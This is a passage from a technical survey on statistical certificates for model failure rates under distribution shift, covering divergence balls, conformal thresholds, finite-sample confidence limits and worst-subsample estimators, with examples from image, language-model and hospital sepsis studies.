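Weber and colleagues calculated 99% certificates for four classifiers: EfficientNet-B7 on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, DenseNet-121 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews, and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They plot each bound against the radius and describe the ImageNet bounds as the first non-vacuous ones at that scale, since the largest dataset in their survey of earlier certificates was MNIST. All four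 models are now old, but the certificate uses only a model's test results, so a current system with the same failure rate and sample size would get the same bound.

They also certified the AUC, the probability that a two-class model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Both examples in the pair can shift, so the squared radius rises from r² to r²(2 − r²), roughly double.

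In the next test, Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random shifts in the class proportions of CIFAR-10 and Yelp by thinning out classes, removing them or adding unseen ones. Every error rate stayed clearly below the certified bound. They explain the gap partly by the random sampling, which may miss the worst shift, and partly by the ball, which also contains shifts within each class. To see how large the second effect can be, suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, with an error rate of 14% on one and 4% on the others, or 5% overall. At r = 0.1, the worst change in the proportions of these classes raises the error rate to 6.0%, while the certified bound is 12.9%.

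The certificate came much closer to the measured rates on coloured MNIST digits. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues then swapped the colours in a growing share of the images. If a share γ keeps the original colours, the Hellinger distance is √(1 − √γ), because no image belongs to both groups. A classifier that is right on every original image and wrong on every swapped one has a failure rate of 1 − γ, and the formula with p = 0 gives the same value at that distance. With 19% of the colours swapped, both are 19%. The bound is close because the experiment reproduces the worst case in the ball. This shows that failure rates can reach the floor, but an ordinary shift would leave a larger gap between the bound and the measured rate.

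### The comparison with Wasserstein certificates

Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein certificates, the dual certificate of Sinha and colleagues and a Lipschitz certificate by Cranko and colleagues, on two-dimensional data. The data came from two Gaussian classes with standard deviation 1, centred 2 units either side of the origin, and the shift moved every point by the same vector. The dual certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein bounds loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound hardly changed.

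The set-up was fair in some important ways. Weber and colleagues chose small, smooth networks and a smooth loss, so the rival methods' assumptions held. A shift of length t has an order-2 Wasserstein distance of t and a Hellinger distance of √(1 − e^(−t²/8)), so every method could use a radius just large enough to include the same shift.

It also favoured the Hellinger bound, because the original and shifted classes overlap heavily. A move of 0.5 gives r = 0.175 and a floor of 6%. If each class had a standard deviation of 0.1, the same move would give r = 0.98 and a floor of 99.8%, but the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.5. Real images and texts may overlap far less than these Gaussians, so a small change to every input can make a Hellinger certificate vacuous. The result shows that the method works well with complicated models, but it doesn't show that Hellinger balls suit shifts that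 move inputs.

### A Hellinger certificate for a language model

In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) applied Weber and colleagues' bound to Llama-2-7b, an older language model. The model received up to 15 retrieved examples with each request. It wrote email subject lines, sentences from given concepts, and descriptions of structured data and restaurants. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference text, so it lay between 0 and 1.

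Kang and colleagues created shifts by reweighting the test examples, and used the old and new weights to calculate the Hellinger distance. The measured losses stayed below the 90% certificates. The certificates rose roughly linearly with the distance, as the standard-deviation term in the formula suggests for small r, and remained informative up to r = 0.2. They are looser than necessary because the proof bounds the average loss under the shifted distribution, which is already a certificate, and then adds two allowances for sampling error.

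In all these tests the experimenters built the shift, so they knew its distance. The bound is a theorem, so only sampling error or a mistake in the code could have put the measured loss above it. Such tests can show how loose the bound is for a particular shift, but not how far a real deployment lies from the test distribution or whether the bound is still useful at that distance. Weber and colleagues describe estimating the Hellinger distance from real data as largely an open problem. Reweighted test sets also leave out the part of the ball that produces the floor, because they contain no new inputs.

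### Rate plus distance

Black-box certificates in recent language-model work mostly use total variation, for which the bound is simply the nominal failure rate plus the distance.

The total variation bound can be larger or smaller than the Hellinger bound, depending on the nominal failure rate. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on systems that may decline to answer, uses CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test mixture. If the pool and the mixture differ in no other way, the total variation distance between them is 0.119 and the Hellinger distance is 0.133. For a nominal failure rate of 1%, the total variation bound is 12.9% and the Hellinger bound is 8.1%. For a nominal rate of 10%, they are 21.9% and 23.8%. A tester who knows both distances can use the smaller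 of the two bounds.

The distance must cover the correct answers as well as the requests, because failures can become more common when the correct answers to some requests change, even if the requests themselves stay the same. *Available Guardrails* found a change in correct answers harder to repair than a change in proportions. At 5% severity, new labels restored the precision of the system's answers to 0.913 only by roughly halving the share of requests it answered.

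Many of these papers start from a *conformal* guarantee. The tester uses labelled calibration examples to pick a cutoff that keeps the expected error rate on a new example within a target. This assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. If the new example comes from a shifted distribution, the bound on the error rate rises to the target plus the total variation distance between the shifted distribution and the calibration distribution.

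Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) derive this bound in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* for software that flags text as possibly written by AI. A failure here is a false alert on a human document. If a screener has a 1% target and the human documents it screens differ from the calibration documents by a total variation distance of 0.02, its expected false-alert rate is at most 3%. The paper is purely theoretical. They add that a numerical certificate needs a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small sample from deployment can't provide for documents in general.

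*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the bound to tool calls, in which a language model sends instructions to other software. It sets a separate cutoff for each role a field can play in the call, and adds only that role's distance. Even without any shift, a target for all fields together would protect a rare role poorly, because a role that makes up 5% of the fields could have an error rate 20 times the overall rate. The paper states that its formula is not a distribution-free certificate for shifted data, since the user must supply the distance.

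### An average over calibration sets

The conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, so the set the tester did draw may give a higher error rate. Mandap and colleagues illustrate this with a single calibration document whose score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The screener flags any new document that scores higher. Averaged over calibration documents, it flags half of all new human documents. But if the calibration document scores 0.3, the screener flags 70% of new human documents, and the bound under shift is 70% plus the distance.

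Larger calibration sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose a screener flags a document only if it scores above all 99 human-written documents in the calibration set. The false-alert rate averages 1% across calibration sets, but about one set in seven gives a rate above 2%.

Certifying a particular system requires a separate test after its cutoff is fixed. Mandap and colleagues calculate that if the system raises no false alerts on 2,995 fresh human-written documents, its false-alert rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. To bound the rate under shift, the tester can then add the distance to 0.1%. The finite-sample Hellinger certificate also applies to one fixed model with a stated confidence.

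Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, show how demanding the stronger statement can be. They studied language models that solve mathematics problems within a limited number of tokens (word fragments). A filter withholds an answer if the model gave low probabilities to too many of its own tokens. The conformal guarantee limits wrong submissions to 6.5% of all problems, on average over calibration sets. When the calibration and test problems were of the same kind, the measured rate met its target in 28 of 36 settings, some of which had a 10% target.

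Chen and Li also tried to certify, with 90% confidence, a limit on the error rate among the answers the filter submits. With ten candidate cutoffs, certifying a 10% limit requires at least 44 submitted answers, even if all are correct. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, they could issue only 3 of 72 certificates, all for an error limit of 30%.

### Transfers where nobody knows the distance

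Chen and Li also applied cutoffs from one set of problems to another. On DAPO, the set used for training, Qwen3.5-4B made so few errors that the calibrated filter accepted every valid answer. With the same cutoffs, the filter accepted wrong answers on 9.83% of Omni-MATH problems with a 4K token limit and 12.83% with an 8K limit, above the 6.5% target. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distances must therefore have been at least 0.033 and 0.063. Calculating these figures required labelled Omni-MATH results, so a user could not have added them to the target beforehand. Recalibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems reduced the rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

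The relevant distance here is between the joint distributions of outcomes and uncertainty scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the distributions of problem texts. Chen and Li show that an even smaller quantity is enough, namely the largest increase at any cutoff in the share of wrong answers that would pass.

*C-GRPO* (2026) does attach distances to real datasets. It trained and calibrated Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for a nominal success rate of 88%. On other test sets, including the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the success rate stayed above the lower bound, which is the nominal rate minus the stated distance. This is weak evidence that the distances are right, because many other distances would also put the bound below the observed rate. If distance were measured between whole question texts, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond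 would hardly overlap, so their total variation distance would be close to 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Cutoffs can transfer well without any allowance for shift. In *CARE* (2026), which limits omissions in medical summaries, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within the 15% target, and the exception reached 15.5%. The cutoffs kept omissions well below the target on the original data, and this margin offset much of the shift's effect. By contrast, in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), fixed cutoffs exceeded the risk target on 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

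*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) replaces the ball with an assumption about missing information. The tester has labelled examples from the old distribution but only unlabelled texts from the new one. A standard correction reweights the old examples to match the new texts on measured features, and uses a model of the loss to reduce the error. This correction goes wrong if the features leave out something that affects both the loss and the shift. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error by a product of three quantities: how poorly the features predict the loss, how uneven the weights are, and the assumed strength of what the features miss.

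Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, moving from the MATH competition problems to altered versions in MATH-Perturb. The standard correction was too optimistic both for superficial changes and for changes to a problem's logic. Changes to the logic required a much larger assumed strength before the bound reached the true performance. Lin and colleagues used labels from the new problems to find that strength, so the test shows that a suitable value exists but doesn't show that a user could have chosen it in advance. For users without such labels, they suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much the estimate changes.

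## Estimating the worst-case rate from a finite test set

The formula for each ball starts from the reference distribution P, but a tester has only a sample from P. More tests reduce the error from sampling, but not the error that arises when the deployment distribution Q differs from P. In *Welfare at Risk*, Lambros and Melo (2026) simulate economic policies and bound the average harm to the people a policy hurts most. They show that a bound estimated on one population can be systematically too optimistic for another, and that taking the worst case over an f-divergence ball makes it valid again if the radius is large enough for the shift.

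### Confidence limits for failure rates

For yes-or-no failures, a tester can handle the two errors in turn by calculating an upper confidence limit for the nominal failure rate p, then putting that limit into the formula for the ball. If the limit is valid, the bound holds for every Q in the ball, so a 95% limit on p gives a 95% certificate.

A system with failure rate p passes 10,000 tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. If a system passes all 10,000, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The table shows how the certificates change as the number of tests grows, if the system never fails.

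| Tests, all passed | 95% limit on p | Likelihood-ratio cap, 2 | Chi-square, 0.1 | KL, 0.1 | Total variation, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.58% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.055% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 0.000006% | 0.0055% | 0.86% | 10% |

Running 100 times as many tests lowers the bound 100-fold under a cap and tenfold for chi-square, but at best halves it for KL and barely changes it for total variation. With a KL ball, evidence for a smaller radius can lower the bound far more than extra tests. At a radius of 0.01, the original 10,000 tests would give a bound of 0.52%, which is lower than the bound from 100 million tests at a radius of 0.1.

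More testing helps when the confidence limit is still far above the true rate. If a system fails 1 of 100 tests, the 95% limit is 4.7% and the bound at KL radius 0.1 is 17%. If it fails 100 of 10,000, the limit is 1.2% and the bound is 8.6%. Further testing could lower the bound only to 8.1%, its value when the rate is known to be 1%.

The confidence limit applies only to p, so a single test supports simultaneous bounds for every divergence and radius. A tester can publish the limit and let users choose their own balls, even several each, without correcting for multiple comparisons.

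These limits assume that the tests are independent, which is often untrue of prompts for language models. Suppose the 10,000 prompts came from 100 templates, and the system either passes every prompt from a template or fails every one. The test then contains only 100 independent results. The 95% limit rises to 3%, and the KL bound rises from 2.8% to 13%.

The same approach works for a Wasserstein ball. The bound of Campi and colleagues adds ρ/R to the share of inputs that have a failing input within distance R. In the earlier example, with R just below 5, ten of the 1,000 test inputs had a failing input within that distance. The 95% upper limit on the share is 1.7%, and adding ρ/R gives a certificate of 2.7%, compared with 2% when the sample was treated as exact. The tester has to choose R before seeing the results, or allow for having tried several values.

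### Plug-in estimates for graded losses

When failures differ in severity, the usual approach is to solve the dual problem with the sample in place of P. The result is the *plug-in estimate* of the worst-case average loss. For a chi-square ball, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* reduces the dual to a search over one number. With the scaling used here, it reads:

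> highest average loss = minimum over η of { √(1 + ρ) × √(E_P[((ℓ − η)⁺)²]) + η }

The tester replaces the average under P with the average over the test inputs. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the plug-in estimate approaches the true worst case as the sample grows, provided that very large losses are rare enough. (Balls that let only some features shift need a different, debiased estimator.)

They also prove that, under regularity conditions, the parameters of a model trained against the worst case have approximately normal sampling error, and explain how to calculate confidence regions. The argument is simpler for an already fixed system. Near the minimum, small errors in the multipliers λ and η hardly change the result, so the estimate behaves like an ordinary average of λf\*((ℓ − η)/λ) over the test inputs. The standard error is the standard deviation of its values across the test inputs,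 divided by √n.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers scored for harm from 0 to 10, the plug-in estimate for a chi-square radius of 0.1 was 0.47. Its standard error is 0.066, more than twice that of the plain average, so an approximate 95% upper limit is 0.58. About 83% of the variance comes from the five answers that scored 10, so the normal approximation behind this limit is not very trustworthy.

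A tester can avoid the approximation by using the limits on the mean and standard deviation from Weber and colleagues' certificate, which hold for any score with a known maximum. In this example, those limits give a 95% certificate of 1.17, which is loose because the limits have to hold for any pattern of scores up to 10. With 100,000 answers in the same proportions, the certificate would be 0.54.

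The plug-in estimate is also too low on average. For any fixed pair of multipliers, the sample average in the dual is correct on average, but the tester picks the pair that gives the lowest value on this particular sample, and that value tends to be low partly by chance. The bias is worst when the sample misses rare, severe losses. Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, so its true worst-case rate at chi-square radius 0.1 is 0.33%. Nine in ten samples of 1,000 inputs contain no failures and give a plug-in estimate of zero. A sample with one failure gives an estimate of 1.1%. Over many samples the estimates average 0.11%, a third of the true value, even though the measured failure rate is correct on average.

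### The statistical price of larger balls

Duchi and Namkoong study how fast the error shrinks for a family of divergences in which f grows like the k-th power of the likelihood ratio. Chi-square has k = 2, and KL is the limit as k approaches 1. For a loss with a known maximum, they prove that the error of the plug-in estimate shrinks at least as fast as these rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

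- n^(−1/2) for k of 2 or more
- n^(−(1 − 1/k)) for k between 1 and 2

Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many tests for k = 2, 8 times as many for k = 1.5 and 64 times as many for k = 1.2. As k approaches 1, the exponent goes to zero, which is consistent with how slowly the KL column falls in the table above.

They also prove that no estimator can improve on these rates for every reference distribution, apart from logarithmic factors. The difficulty comes from losses so rare that the sample may not contain them. If one system never fails and another fails on 1 in n inputs, a sample of n inputs from the second contains no failures about 37% of the time, which makes the two indistinguishable. Yet the worst-case rate is zero for the first and roughly n^(−(1 − 1/k)) for the second. For one fixed distribution that meets the regularity conditions, the error can still shrink like 1/√n.

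The theorem's constants are too large to give a usable margin of error. For a chi-square radius of 0.1, 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, its bound on the error is about 12 times the maximum possible loss. Reducing that bound to a tenth of the maximum loss would take roughly 275 million tests. The theorem is useful for comparing balls, but a tester who needs a numerical bound should use a confidence limit.

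### Robust validation

Cauchois and colleagues use the two-coin relation in reverse, starting from the failure rate a user will accept after a shift and setting up the system to meet it. Their system outputs a set of possible labels for each input, and it fails when the set leaves out the correct one. The *coverage* is one minus the failure rate. A score measures how badly each label fits the input, and the set includes every label whose score is at or below a threshold.

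Without a shift, a threshold set just above 95% of the calibration scores gives about 95% coverage. Keeping 95% coverage throughout a chi-square ball of radius 0.1 requires a nominal failure rate of 1.35%, so the threshold has to exceed 98.65% of the calibration scores.

Cauchois and colleagues prove that using a sample in place of P lowers coverage by order 1/n, and they give a slightly higher threshold that removes the loss. The guarantee is an average over calibration samples. The sample must also be large enough to contain scores as extreme as the threshold, which takes at least 74 calibration examples in the chi-square example. For 95% coverage in a KL ball, Hu and colleagues calculated nominal rates of 0.27% at radius 0.1 and 4 in 100 billion at radius 1, which imply about 370 and 25 billion examples. With fewer examples, the only safe prediction set is the one that contains every label.

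If the real shift is larger than the chosen radius, the guarantee weakens gradually. With the threshold set for a chi-square radius of 0.1, the failure rate can reach 6.5% if the true divergence is 0.2, and 12.9% if it is 1. The divergence measures only the shift in the scores.

To choose the radius, Cauchois and colleagues look for subsets of their existing data where coverage is poor. They draw random directions in the space of input features and, along each one, divide out slabs, which are sets of inputs between two parallel planes. Among all slabs that contain at least a set share of the data, such as a third, they find the one with the worst coverage. They set the threshold so that, for most of the directions drawn, even the worst slab has the target coverage. They then choose the radius for which the worst-case formula gives that threshold. A faster version uses regression to find the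 direction in which the scores rise most, then checks slabs only along that direction.

Future data may shift towards groups that are already present but rare in the calibration data, and the method is designed for this kind of shift. The paper proves that the faster version finds the worst direction under strong assumptions, and describes the overall approach as well motivated but still heuristic. A shift towards inputs unlike any in the calibration data could be much worse than every slab.

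They tested the method on nine regression datasets, reweighting the test inputs along the direction in which they varied most. Standard prediction intervals often missed their 95% target, sometimes by a lot, even when the shift was small. With a chi-square radius of 0.01, the method raised average coverage above the target on five datasets where the standard intervals had missed it. The input shifts on all five were larger than the radius, with divergences of 0.02 to 0.05 on four datasets and 3.65 on the other. The method probably still worked because the scores shifted less than the inputs, or because the shifts were milder than the worst case.

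The more realistic tests used new versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which other researchers had built by following the original collection procedures, without trying to make the images harder. A ResNet-50 classifier with standard thresholds covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images instead of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images instead of 90%, so the failure rate at least doubled on both. Thresholds from the robust method gave higher coverage on all three datasets, however the radius was set, and the prediction sets were not much larger. These shifts came from new data collection rather than an experimenter's reweighting, so the result is better evidence for the heuristic than the regression tests are.

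### Thresholds for shifts that move inputs

Chi-square and KL balls exclude any shift to inputs that have zero probability under P. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a ball with two parameters. Every input may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the inputs may then be replaced by anything. This reduces to a total variation ball when ε = 0 and a Wasserstein ball of infinite order when ρ = 0.

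Suppose a system fails when a score S exceeds a threshold t, and ε is now the most that a small move can change the score. The worst case is then:

> worst-case failure rate = P(S > t − ε) + ρ

The adversary raises every score by ε, then turns a further share ρ of passing inputs into failures. To estimate the worst-case rate, a tester can count the test inputs that score above t − ε, take an upper confidence limit on their share and add ρ. If 20 of 10,000 inputs score above t − ε and ρ is 1%, the worst-case rate is at most 1.29% with 95% confidence.

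Aolaritei and colleagues tested their thresholds on MNIST and ImageNet by adding noise to every pixel and changing 1% to 5% of the labels. Standard thresholds lost more coverage as the corruption grew. Their own thresholds met the 90% coverage target throughout, as did the chi-square thresholds of Cauchois and colleagues. The two methods gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the chi-square sets were much larger on MNIST. Aolaritei and colleagues had to tune the chi-square radius by hand for each shift, and found that coverage was very sensitive to it.

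They had no full proof for their own ε either. It requires a Lipschitz constant for the score, and the constant they could estimate from data gave a loose bound. They used 2 instead because it was enough to keep the coverage valid in all their tests. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from new camera locations, they tried a range of values for ε and ρ. The best combinations reached 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 classes in each prediction set. But finding those combinations required labelled images from the new cameras, and they leave automatic estimation to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold, along with an f-divergence version, to plan safe movements.

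*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to allow for sampling error in a threshold. Conformal methods move to a more extreme score in the sample. For example, to be 95% sure of covering 99% of new inputs with 1,000 calibration scores, a tester should use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. Wasserstein methods add a fixed margin to the score. If the highest scores are far apart, moving from the tenth to the fifth can raise the threshold much more than necessary, and a well-chosen margin may avoid this. However, the size of the margin depends on properties of the unknown distribution. The conformal correction works for any distribution, so it seems safer for a certificate.

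Sampling error and shift can also be measured on the same scale. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026) start from the coverage that a particular calibration sample produces. If the examples are independent and there is no shift, this coverage varies between samples according to a known beta distribution. A shift in the test data moves the whole distribution, and dependence between calibration examples changes its shape. They measure both effects by Wasserstein distance and use the result to bound the chance of drawing a bad calibration sample. Their examples include clustered data, as in the template example above.

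*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage using the Wasserstein distance between the old and new score distributions. Scores are single numbers, so this distance is easy to calculate from samples. But the bound applies to the average gap over all coverage targets from 0 to 100%, and most users care about one high target. Coverage can't fall as the threshold rises, so if the average gap is T, the gap at any one target is at most √(2T). An average gap of half a percentage point could therefore occur alongside a 10-point rise in the failure rate at the threshold in use. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance between the joint distributions of inputs and answers to derive a related bound on the coverage gap for individual inputs, averaged over the inputs.

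### A certificate for gains across clients

A worst-case estimate can also show whether an improvement would survive a shift. Jiang and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Federated Nonparametric Regression with Heterogeneous Clients*, study clients, such as hospitals, that build a shared predictor without pooling their data. Each client has to decide whether to mix the shared predictor into its own. The *gain* on an input is the reduction in squared prediction error from doing so, and a client estimates it on a separate audit sample. If the gain has mean μ and variance v, its average under any distribution in a KL ball of radius ρ is at least:

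> μ − √(2ρv) − cρ

The constant c limits how heavy the lower tail of the gain can be. Setting the formula to zero gives the largest shift at which it still guarantees a benefit. When c = 0, this shift is μ²/(2v), so a client with a small but consistent gain can tolerate a larger shift than one with a bigger but erratic gain.

In a simulation with 30 clients and an audit sample of 500, the mean gain was 0.061 without a shift. At a KL radius of 0.04, the exact worst case averaged 0.020 and the estimated certificate averaged 0.017. The estimated certificate was positive in 98.6% of runs at that radius and in every run at radii up to 0.02. A positive estimate does not prove a benefit, so Jiang and Vidyashankar also calculate a lower confidence bound. This bound held in 93.3% to 93.7% of runs, slightly below its nominal 95%. They calculated c from the known simulation model, but a real client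 would have to justify a value from limited data on the tail.

They distinguish the gain of the predictors a client has now from the average gain if everyone refitted their predictors on new data. An audit sample is enough to estimate the current gain. In another of their simulations, 95% intervals based only on audit error contained the average gain after refitting in 52% to 81% of runs. Adding the uncertainty from refitting raised this to 93% to 95%. A certificate for one fixed model likewise doesn't carry over to a retrained version, even if the training procedure and the distribution of inputs stay the same.

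## Limiting the ball to plausible kinds of shift

A divergence ball contains many deployments that nobody expects. In the earlier example where all failures are in one language, the worst case in a KL ball of radius 0.53 was 9.0%, because the adversary could increase the weight of the failing inputs alone. A new market or a change of season is unlikely to make only the failing inputs more common.

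One way to limit the ball is to let only part of the distribution change. If only the mix of languages can change, the adversary can't make failures in a language more common without also making that language's correctly handled requests more common, and the worst-case failure rate at the same radius falls to 5.0%.

### Fixed and changeable variables

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, by Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, develops this idea for medical models. The user chooses some variables to hold fixed and others that may change. The fixed variables keep the distribution they had in testing, while the changeable ones may take a new distribution for each value of the fixed ones. The remaining variables depend on both sets as they did in testing. For example, a user could study a change in how often doctors order a blood test by fixing patients' age and disease status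 and letting the test orders change.

The user also chooses a size s between 0 and 1. The *worst subsample* is the share s of the test data with the highest average loss, subject to two rules. First, the adversary can select patients only by their fixed and changeable variables, so it can favour a kind of patient on whom the system often fails but can't pick out individual failures. Second, it must take the same share s at every value of the fixed variables, so their distribution stays the same. This is equivalent to capping the likelihood ratio of the changeable variables, given the fixed ones, at 1/s.

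Suppose half of a hospital's patients are young and half are old, and doctors test 20% of each group. A diagnostic system fails on 1% of untested and 3% of tested young patients, and on 4% of untested and 12% of tested old patients. Its nominal failure rate is 3.5%. The table gives the worst-case rate for three subsample sizes.

| What may shift | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 7% | 17.5% | 35% |
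| Age and test ordering | 5.6% | 8% | 12% |
| Test ordering only | 4.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

In the last row, the worst subsample of size 0.5 takes half of each age group, including everyone who had a test. Testing rises from 20% to 40%, and the failure rate rises to 4.5%. At size 0.2, every patient in the subsample has had a test, so smaller sizes can't raise the failure rate further. When age may shift too, the worst half contains only old patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw a similar effect with a real diagnostic model. The age distribution of the worst subsample changed substantially when all the features could shift, and stayed the same when only test ordering could.

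### Estimating the loss on the worst subsample

With four kinds of patient, the group averages are enough. With many variables or continuous ones, the tester has to predict the average loss for each kind of patient. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the test data into folds. For each fold, they use the other folds to fit a model that predicts the loss from the fixed and changeable variables. They also fit a threshold η for each value of the fixed variables, so that a share s of the patients with that value have a predicted loss above η. The patients above the threshold form the estimated worst subsample.

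Averaging the predicted losses of the selected patients would carry the model's errors into the result. The *debiased* estimator adds a correction, the gap between each selected patient's actual and predicted loss. With the correction, a patient with actual loss ℓ contributes

> η + (ℓ − η)/s if selected, and η if not

and the estimate is the average contribution. The predictions now decide only who is selected. Small errors in them matter little, because the patients they wrongly include or leave out have expected losses close to the threshold. The prediction error can therefore shrink more slowly than 1/√n, roughly as slowly as n^(−1/3), and the estimate will still have approximately normal error of order 1/√n. The standard deviation of the contributions then gives a confidence interval in the usual way.

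The interval widens as s falls because the formula divides each selected patient's loss by s. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that this introduces a factor of 1/s² into the variance. Because only a share s of the patients are selected, the variance for yes-or-no failures grows at a net rate closer to 1/s. With 10,000 patients and s = 0.01, the estimate depends on about 100 of them.

Larger prediction errors tend to make the estimate too optimistic. If the model selects the wrong patients, the estimator measures the loss on another subsample of the same size, and that loss cannot exceed the loss on the worst subsample. This matters most when s is small, because fitted models tend to smooth over small groups with high losses.

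Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, dispute that this estimator is debiased. They call the proof incorrect because it treats the threshold as a separate quantity to estimate, whereas their own estimator finds it as part of the worst-case calculation. The objection doesn't seem to hold for small errors in the threshold η. Raising η by a small amount e adds e to every patient's contribution and subtracts e/s from the contributions of the selected share s, so the average does not change.

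### A test at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 emergency department visits over four years at Hospital A, and 2.1% of the visits involved sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained two random forests on the rest, using 17 features drawn from vital signs, lab tests and demographics. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other to stay stable when doctors change which patients they test. For the evaluation, they held demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering change.

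They then compared the prediction for the ordinary model with its accuracy at Hospital B, which belongs to the same health network and supplied 96,574 visits. The two hospitals had very similar age distributions, but doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients at Hospital B and 11% at Hospital A. The worst subsample of size 0.39 in the Hospital A data also had an ordering rate of 23%, so they used the worst-case accuracy at that size as the prediction. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at Hospital A, but its accuracy at Hospital B roughly equalled the predicted worst case and was well inside the 95% confidence interval.

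This is better evidence than a test on artificially reweighted data, because the shift was real and the prediction used no diagnoses from Hospital B. It also suggests the restricted bound was not very loose in this case. But a single site can't show how often such predictions hold, and a hospital in another network might differ in many more ways. The size of 0.39 also came from Hospital B's ordering rate, which a developer could look up only if they knew the model would be deployed there.

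Matching the overall ordering rate doesn't prove that Hospital B was inside the ball either. A ball of size 0.39 allows the ordering rate to rise by a factor of at most 2.6 within each group of patients. The overall rate rose by a factor of 2.1, so the rate in some groups may well have risen by more than 2.6. The analysis also held disease status fixed, but sepsis was more common at Hospital B, at 2.8% of visits. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B. Some of the observed fall in accuracy could therefore come from the higher rate of sepsis rather than from test ordering.

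The analysis also helps to compare models and write warnings. The model trained for stability did better on its worst subsamples than the ordinary model did on its own, and the difference was significant at sizes of 0.1 and below. The ordinary model beat qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use, at every size. The correlation between having a test and having sepsis was weaker in smaller worst subsamples. Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the ordinary model would do worse in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though doubling the test-ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

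### Subpopulations defined by chosen attributes

Li and colleagues hold nothing fixed. The user lists attributes, such as age, race or prompt length, and the method finds the highest average loss over all subpopulations defined by those attributes that make up at least a share s of the data. This is the "age and test ordering" row in the table above. The user doesn't have to list the groups in advance, which is useful because failures may be concentrated in particular combinations of attributes. In data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, prediction error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone.

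The tightness of the bound depends on which attributes are chosen. If they include the whole input and the correct answer, the bound is the same as under the full likelihood-ratio cap. With a single attribute, the bound may be close to the nominal rate but will miss any group that the attribute doesn't separate. Li and colleagues prove error bounds that depend on the attributes only through how well a model can use them to predict the loss on new data. The attributes can therefore be as complex as a text description of the input, if the prediction is good enough.

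They suggest setting s to the size of a group that the user already wants to protect. In the warfarin data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the total, so s = 5% covers every group of that size. A user can also set the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest s that meets it. In the example above, a limit of 8% gives s = 20%, so any group defined by age and testing that makes up at least 20% of patients has a failure rate of at most 8%.

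### Parametric shifts

Limiting the subsample size doesn't guarantee a realistic shift. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag give an example where doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If the subsample is smaller than 27% of the population, the worst case contains only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who weren't, because there are enough of these patients to fill it. A likelihood-ratio cap of only 3.7 therefore allows a shift in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

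Another approach describes the shift with a few numbers that a user can interpret. In the testing example, one number adds to the log-odds of ordering a test. Adding 1 for everyone raises the testing rate from 27% to 50% for healthy patients and from 73% to 88% for sick ones. A second number can make the change differ between the two groups, and the user can limit that difference separately. The approach can model several shifts at once, such as a change in ages together with a change in testing. It assumes that the data record the variables that shift and that the user has chosen the right form for the change.

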